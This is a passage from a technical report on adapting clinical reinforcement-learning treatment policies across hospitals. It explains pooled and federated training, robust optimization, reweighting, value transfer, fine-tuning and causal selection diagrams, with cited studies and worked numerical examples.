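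Monitoring can also detect when the policy leads patients into states that are rare in the training data, which no check on old records could reveal. Suppose a detector flags 5% of patients at admission, both during the silent trial and after launch. On their third day, it flags 5% during the silent trial but 20% after launch. The patients arriving at the hospital look the same as before, so the policy's own treatments are a likely cause. The hospital should then stop giving recommendations in those later states until it has checked its predictions for them.

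## Learning from several hospitals and adapting to a new one

A hospital that finds its patients differ from those in the training data can adapt the policy if it has enough records. Otherwise, it depends on how the developers trained the policy. They can train on data from several hospitals, hoping that one resembles the target, or choose a policy that should do tolerably well across a range of plausible hospitals.

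### Pooled training of prediction models

Pooled training treats the records of several hospitals as one dataset. This can help because the patients are more varied, not only because there are more of them. Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023) found in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* that prediction models trained on several groups of patients can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

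In a larger test, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used 311,400 stays from AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV to train neural networks that predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. On the dataset used for training, AUROC was 0.838–0.869 for death, 0.823–0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749–0.824 for sepsis. On other datasets it fell by as much as 0.2. The largest drop occurred when a kidney injury model trained on AmsterdamUMCdb was tested on eICU.

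The researchers then trained models on three archives and tested them on the fourth. These pooled models roughly matched the best model trained on any single archive, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because developers don't know in advance which archive would suit a new hospital best. However, the pooled models often overestimated patients' risk, so a hospital would need to recalibrate them.

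Rockenschaub's team also tried five training methods designed to favor relationships that hold at more than one hospital, but none consistently beat ordinary pooled training. VREx raised AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in the other three archives, most notably from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the training archive where the model does worst, was the only method that never did significantly worse than ordinary training. It did significantly better in two of 12 comparisons, but at the study's threshold of p < 0.1, about one of the 12 would appear different by chance.

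A model can score as well at a new hospital as at its original one and still do worse than a model trained locally. The sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on the same test, 0.055 higher than the transferred model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever the new dataset is large enough. Liang and colleagues made the same comparison for sepsis policies moved between three archives.

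Variety among the training hospitals may explain why models transfer well within eICU. The archive has 208 hospitals, so one left out of training probably resembles at least one that was included. The estimated value of Liang and colleagues' policies also barely changed on 62 held-out eICU hospitals.

Simpler models may also transfer better. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models between a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV. Logistic regression and similar models transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often fitted local patterns too closely.

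### Why pooled treatment records can mislead

Predicting what will happen under usual care is easier than learning what would happen under a different treatment. Pooling data from several hospitals can help with learning about other treatments because the data then cover a wider range of treatment decisions. For example, clinicians at UCSF added vasopressin much earlier than those at UPMC, so a pooled dataset would contain many early and many late starts.

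Pooling the records would also mix the effect of timing with every other difference between California and Pittsburgh. Suppose a drug has no effect, and two hospitals of equal size differ in the quality of their other care. The first gives the drug to 80% of its patients, and 85% of all its patients survive. The second gives it to 20%, and 65% of all its patients survive. In the pooled records, 81% of treated patients survive but only 69% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to save 12 lives per hundred patients treated.

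Comparing patients only within the same hospital removes this false benefit. An algorithm can make that comparison if the state includes a hospital label, but a new hospital's label will not appear in the training data. Developers can instead include characteristics that a new hospital can supply, such as its number of beds or staffing level. These remove the false benefit only if they account for the relevant differences in care.

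Pooling has a less predictable effect on confounding by unrecorded severity. In the earlier example, hospital S gives a helpful drug mainly to severe patients and hospital T gives it mainly to mild ones. If each hospital supplies half the pooled records, the two biases cancel and an algorithm learns the true values. If S supplies more than 60% of the patients, the drug appears harmful. Researchers could not tell from the records which mixture gives the true values, since neither hospital recorded severity.

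A pooled policy also suits the average of the training hospitals, which may not resemble any one of them. For example, suppose a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in type A patients and lowers it by 15 points in type B patients, but nobody records the type. Pooling equal numbers of patients from a hospital with 10% type B and one with 80% produces a dataset with 45% type B, where withholding the drug is slightly better on average. The pooled policy would therefore withhold it at both hospitals, and at the first, 7.5 more patients per hundred would die than if everyone received it.

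Rockenschaub's result is encouraging for the parts of a policy that resemble prediction, such as recognizing a deteriorating patient from differently recorded data. It provides little evidence about whether pooling hospitals' data improves the choice of treatment. In Killian and colleagues' simulated transfer, a policy learned from both hospitals' records did worse than the source hospital's policy used unchanged.

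### Federated learning

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own records. In the usual method, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on local patients' records and returns only the changes to the model, which the server averages to produce a new one. These steps repeat until the model stops improving.

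Federated prediction models often perform almost as well as pooled ones. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports nearly the same performance for federated and pooled models that predicted death, tuberculosis and AIDS-related cancer in 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries.

Hospitals with few patients gain most from federated training. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 for neural networks but only 0.002 for logistic regression. The statistically significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

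Treatment policies need a different procedure, because hospitals may differ in how patients respond. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the expected reward at hospital k into a common part and a local part:

r_k(s, a) = φ₀(s, a) · θ₀ + φ₁(s, a) · θ_k

Here φ₀ and φ₁ are lists of features of the state and treatment. The effects θ₀ are the same at every hospital, while θ_k and the transition probabilities can differ by hospital. The common features can include hospital characteristics, such as size. A single hospital can't estimate the effect of its size, because size never varies within its records.

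The algorithm has three steps:

1. Each hospital learns a pessimistic policy and value function from its own records.
2. Each hospital sends out two sets of totals. One contains the products of the features with each other, and the other contains the products of the features with the estimated long-term reward.
3. Each hospital combines everyone's totals with its own data, estimates θ₀ and its own local effects again, and learns a new pessimistic policy.

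Linear regression can be fitted using only totals that each hospital computes from its own records, so the hospitals need to exchange data only once and no patient's record leaves its hospital.

The gain depends on how much the hospitals have in common. If the data cover all features well, the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove on a policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks, compared with purely local learning, by a factor of roughly

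√[(d₀/d) × (n_k/N) + d₁/d]

where d₀ of the d features are common and d₁ are local, n_k is the number of patients at hospital k, and N is the number at all hospitals. With ten hospitals of equal size and 80% of features in common, the factor is 0.53, so the bound is about half as large. With only 20% in common it is 0.91, and nine other hospitals' data have hardly helped.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to 25,568 sepsis courses from MIMIC-IV. The policy chose among three fluid levels at each of five four-hour steps, and the reward was higher when lactate was lower. The federated policy had a significantly higher estimated value than the locally learned policies or a majority vote among them.

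The "sites" in this test were nine care units at one Boston hospital, so they shared laboratories, record systems and many protocols. The value estimates came from importance sampling, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and they were based on lactate rather than survival. The test shows that the method can run on clinical data and combine information across units, but not that the resulting policies would work across hospitals. The HIV and Covid-19 studies did cross hospitals, but they built prediction models rather than treatment policies.

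The method also produces a policy only for each participating hospital, so a new hospital would need local records to estimate θ_k. It would also need to record its data in the same way as the others. If one hospital reports norepinephrine as tartrate and the rest report it as base, its totals will distort the common effects, and researchers who never see individual records will have trouble finding the error.

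### Planning for the worst plausible hospital

Robust optimization requires no records from the target, only a judgment about how different it might be. Developers define a set U(s, a) of transition probabilities that they consider plausible for each state and treatment. The algorithm then assumes the least favorable member of the set whenever it compares treatments:

V(s) = max over a of { min over T in U(s, a) of [ r + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] }

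The pessimism in conservative learning guards against a shortage of source data, so it can be weaker when there are more source patients. The set U represents differences between hospitals, which more source data do not reduce.

In the two-type drug example, suppose type B patients could make up anywhere from 10% to 80% of a hospital's patients. Under either choice, survival is lowest at 80%, where it is 0.66 if everyone receives the drug and 0.76 if nobody does, so the policy chosen by robust optimization withholds the drug. Compared with treating everyone, this lowers survival by 0.075 at a hospital like the source, where the share is 10%, and raises it by 0.10 where the share is 80%.

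| Policy | Survival with 10% type B | Survival with 80% type B | Largest loss against the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.870 | 0.660 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.795 | 0.760 | 0.075 |
| Treat a random 43% | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.043 |

The last row applies a different principle, which is to minimize the largest regret across hospitals. Regret is the loss compared with the best choice for each hospital. Liao and colleagues describe a method by Carranza and Athey (2025) that applies this principle to mixtures of source hospitals. Using regret avoids judging a policy by its results at hospitals where every option does badly. In this example, minimizing the largest regret means assigning treatment at random, which clinicians would be unlikely to accept outside a trial.

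The robust choice depends only on the highest proportion of type B patients in the assumed range. If that proportion never exceeded 40%, the drug would be the better choice even in the worst case. The δ type of sepsis varied from 5% to 23% across 12 hospitals. If type B varied by the same amount, the algorithm would treat everyone, but extending the range to 80% as a precaution would reverse that decision.

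Robust optimization also does not account for how common the worst-case hospitals are. If 5% of hospitals had 80% type B patients and the rest had 10%, treating everyone would save an average of 6.6 lives per hundred patients across the hospitals. Robust optimization would still produce a policy that withholds the drug. Treating no one is better on average only if more than 43% of hospitals have 80% type B patients.

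Long stays make the method even more cautious, because the formula allows the worst case to occur at every step. Small extra risks add up over the whole stay, as in the earlier 20-step example. A real hospital that does badly in one patient state may do well in others, so it may never match the worst case at every step. Developers can rule out these unrealistic combinations by linking the steps, for example by requiring one case mix throughout a stay, but this makes the calculation much harder.

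A wide range does not correct confounding either. At hospital S, recorded survival is 0.63 with the drug and 0.82 without it, but the true values are 0.75 and 0.70. A range of 0.12 on either side of each recorded value includes both true values. The worst case is then 0.51 with the drug and 0.70 without it, so the algorithm still wrongly withholds the drug. Its guarantee of at least 0.70 survival holds, but giving the drug would have raised survival to 0.75.

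### Reweighting, value transfer and fine-tuning

Even a modest number of local records can replace some of this guesswork. Three common methods need progressively more information from the target.

| Method | Needed from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Patients' recorded conditions | The same state and treatment lead to the same results at both hospitals |
| Value transfer | Conditions, treatments and next states | Patients in the same next state have the same prospects at both hospitals |
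| Fine-tuning | Conditions, treatments and final outcomes | The best local policy is close to the source policy, and local records are informative about treatment effects |

**Reweighting** makes the source patients resemble the target's. Each source patient's weight is the share of such patients at the target divided by their share at the source. In the earlier example of a drug that helps only patients with medium lactate, 30% of source patients have low lactate, 50% medium and 20% high, while the target's shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The weights are therefore 1, 0.4 and 2.5.

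With these weights, an algorithm that can only choose a lactate threshold for treatment would correctly recommend treating nobody at the target hospital. From that hospital, it would need only patients' lactate values, not their treatments or outcomes. The weighting reduces precision, because 1,000 weighted patients are only as informative as about 610 equally weighted ones.

When there are many variables, researchers can get the weights from a classifier that estimates which hospital a patient came from. If they train it on equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a source patient with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Reweighting can't make up for kinds of patients who never appear in the source data, because there are no records of them to weight.

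Reweighting fails when the hospitals differ in something unrecorded. In the two-type drug example with a blood marker, the best source policy withholds the drug from patients with a raised marker and treats the rest. Reweighting to match the target's share of raised markers gives an estimated survival of 0.816 under this policy. The true figure is 0.754, because patients with a normal marker are much more often type B at the target than at the source.

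**Value transfer** uses local records for what happens next and source records for what happens in the long run:

Q_target(s, a) = r + γ Σ T_target(s′ | s, a) V_source(s′)

This is attractive when the target hospital has few deaths to learn from. Each stay provides only one final outcome, but it provides an example of a transition for every four-hour block.

Suppose that at the target hospital, a low fluid dose leaves 80% of patients stable and 20% in shock. A high dose leaves 75% stable, 5% in shock and 20% on a ventilator. At the source, survival is 0.90 for stable patients, 0.50 for those in shock and 0.80 for those on a ventilator. With these values, expected survival is 0.82 for the low dose and 0.86 for the high dose. But if survival on a ventilator at the target is only 0.50, perhaps because the unit has few trained staff, expected survival with the high dose is 0.80 and the low dose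 is better. The policy would choose the wrong dose even with accurate transition probabilities for the target, because the survival rate for ventilated patients came from the source.

**Fine-tuning** starts with the source model and continues training on the target's records, usually with small steps or a penalty for moving far from the starting point. For a single treatment effect, the result resembles a weighted average:

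combined effect = (n × local estimate + k × source estimate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of local patients, and the source evidence has the same weight as k local patients. In the two-type example, the drug's effect on survival is +0.075 at the source and −0.10 at the target. If k is 1,000, the combined estimate turns negative only after about 750 local patients. A smaller k would correct the policy sooner but make it more sensitive to chance variation in the local data. With 50 treated and 50 untreated local patients, the 95% margin of error for the effect is about 0.18.

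Local records can also make a good policy worse, even when their outcomes train a prediction model well. Suppose a policy correctly gives the drug that raises survival by 0.05, and hospital S fine-tunes the policy on its own records. Hospital S gives the drug mainly to severe patients, so in the hospital's records the drug appears to lower survival by 0.19. With k at 1,000, about 260 patients are enough to reverse the policy's recommendation.

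Studies of prediction models suggest when fine-tuning is worthwhile. In the HIV study, further training at each site often improved the federated models, though not for every outcome. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found outside data or models useful only when a hospital had little or no data of its own. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, about a tool that three Dutch hospitals use, adds that local implementation takes time and money.

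Gazi and colleagues describe a program that starts from old data and keeps learning while in use. This can correct a mismatch between past and present patients, and it is the only approach here that collects data on what happens under the new policy. But the risk of harming patients limits how much the program can experiment. In intensive care, it might be acceptable to vary doses within a range that clinicians already consider equivalent.

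Killian and colleagues' counterfactually guided policy transfer combined several of these ideas, and its best settings followed no obvious pattern as the hospitals became more different. A hospital faces the same difficulty when choosing k or any similar setting. It can try several values and compare the resulting policies on local records, but that requires off-policy evaluation.

### Selection diagrams

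The methods so far assume that some part of the source hospital's data also applies to the target. A selection diagram makes this assumption explicit. Researchers start with an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, such as from severity to dose and from dose to survival. They then add a square node pointing to each variable whose causes may work differently at the two hospitals.

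To find out whether a treatment effect carries over, they delete all arrows into the treatment, because a policy will now decide it. They then check whether a square node is still connected to the outcome once they hold certain recorded variables fixed. If it isn't, the effect among patients with the same values of those variables is the same at both hospitals. The location of the square determines the answer:

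- **On the dose.** Only the doctors' habits differ. The treatment effect carries over unchanged.
- **On a recorded characteristic, such as age.** Effects within each age group carry over, provided that age has no unrecorded causes in common with survival. Researchers then average them using the target's age distribution, which is reweighting.
- **On an unrecorded patient type.** The source alone cannot supply the average effect at the target.
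- **On survival.** Patients respond differently or receive different background care, so the source alone is again insufficient.

An effect can carry over from one hospital to another even when it is unknown, as with hospitals S and T, which differ only in how doctors choose patients. Researchers must both estimate the effect at the source and transfer it to the target, and the diagram addresses only the transfer.

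### Combining two sources under unmeasured confounding

The framework of Liao and colleagues tackles both problems by taking different pieces from different hospitals. One source responds to treatment as the target does but has a different mix of patients. Another has the target's mix but responds differently. If w is a recorded variable that the treatment does not affect, such as patient type, the target's transition probabilities are

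p_target(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ p₁(s′ | s, w, do(a)) × p₂(w | s)

The sum runs over the values of w, and "do(a)" means that a policy sets the treatment, whatever doctors would have chosen.

Suppose two hospitals start recording patients' types in the drug example. The first has 10% type B patients and provides the survival rates for each type. The second has 80% type B patients, like the target, but its survival rates don't apply to the target because its other care is different. Combining the first hospital's rates with the second's proportions gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66 with the drug and 0.76 without it, which are the correct values for the target. A target that records patients' types but has too few outcomes to learn from can itself serve as the second hospital. The finished policy doesn't need the patient's type as an input.

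The first factor in the formula is an effect of treatment, so confounding can distort it. The framework corrects for this with an instrumental variable Z. It looks for a function g whose errors average zero at every value of the instrument:

E₁[ s′ − g(s, a, w) | s, Z ] = 0

An ordinary regression would instead make the errors average zero at every dose, which mixes the dose's effect with the doctors' reasons for choosing it. The algorithm keeps all models that fit these equations about equally well, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. For more complicated diagrams, an existing algorithm determines whether a formula can combine the available sources and, if so, finds it.

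Liao and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best one for the target as both datasets grow. For decisions over a whole stay, the proof requires that:

- the instrument affects the next state and reward only through treatment, and has no link to the hidden factors;
- the instrument varies enough to distinguish every candidate function g;
- researchers know which mechanisms may differ at each source;
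- w is unaffected by treatment and, among patients in the same state, unrelated to the hidden factors;
- both sources cover the states and treatments that the best target policy would produce, and the first also covers the target's values of w;
- the next state follows a normal distribution, and linear functions of known features describe the relationships.

The bound on the policy's shortfall is roughly proportional to

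H² × [ √(C₁C_w / (L²K₁)) + √(C₂ / K₂) ]

H is the number of steps, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of patient courses from the two sources. L measures how informative the instrument is, C₁ and C₂ measure how poorly each source covers the target policy's path, and C_w does the same for w. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many patients. An instrument half as informative doubles the first term. If the best target policy always gives a dose that clinicians at the first source gave 2% of the time, C₁ is 50, and that source needs 50 times as many patients as it would with perfect coverage.

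The evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments on simulated data. In an experiment with a single decision, the error in the estimated treatment effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Simplified versions leveled off at higher errors, near 0.31 for plain pooling, 0.30 for a version without instruments, and 0.24 for a version that used only the first source. They stopped improving because of bias, which more data cannot remove. But with 250 records per source, the full method's error was several times larger than any of these levels.

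A second experiment had four states, four treatments and five steps. The full method's shortfall from the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 courses per source to 0.005 with 32,000, while pooling's shortfall stayed near 0.44. When the researchers lengthened the stay, the simplified versions became more biased, but the full method's shortfall stayed about the same.

The researchers built these simulations to satisfy the main causal assumptions, so the instruments were valid and the differences between sources were known. With hospital records, researchers would have to justify each assumption using knowledge of how the hospitals work. Boston and Amsterdam, for example, may differ in patients, recording, background care and doctors' habits all at once, which could leave no shared mechanism to transfer from one to the other.

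Good instruments are also scarce. The randomly assigned threshold in the VASSPR trial is promising, but it has only two settings, so it provides two equations for each patient state. That may be enough to compare giving vasopressin with withholding it. But a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor has 25 unknown values in each state, and two equations can't determine them without strong assumptions about how the values are related.
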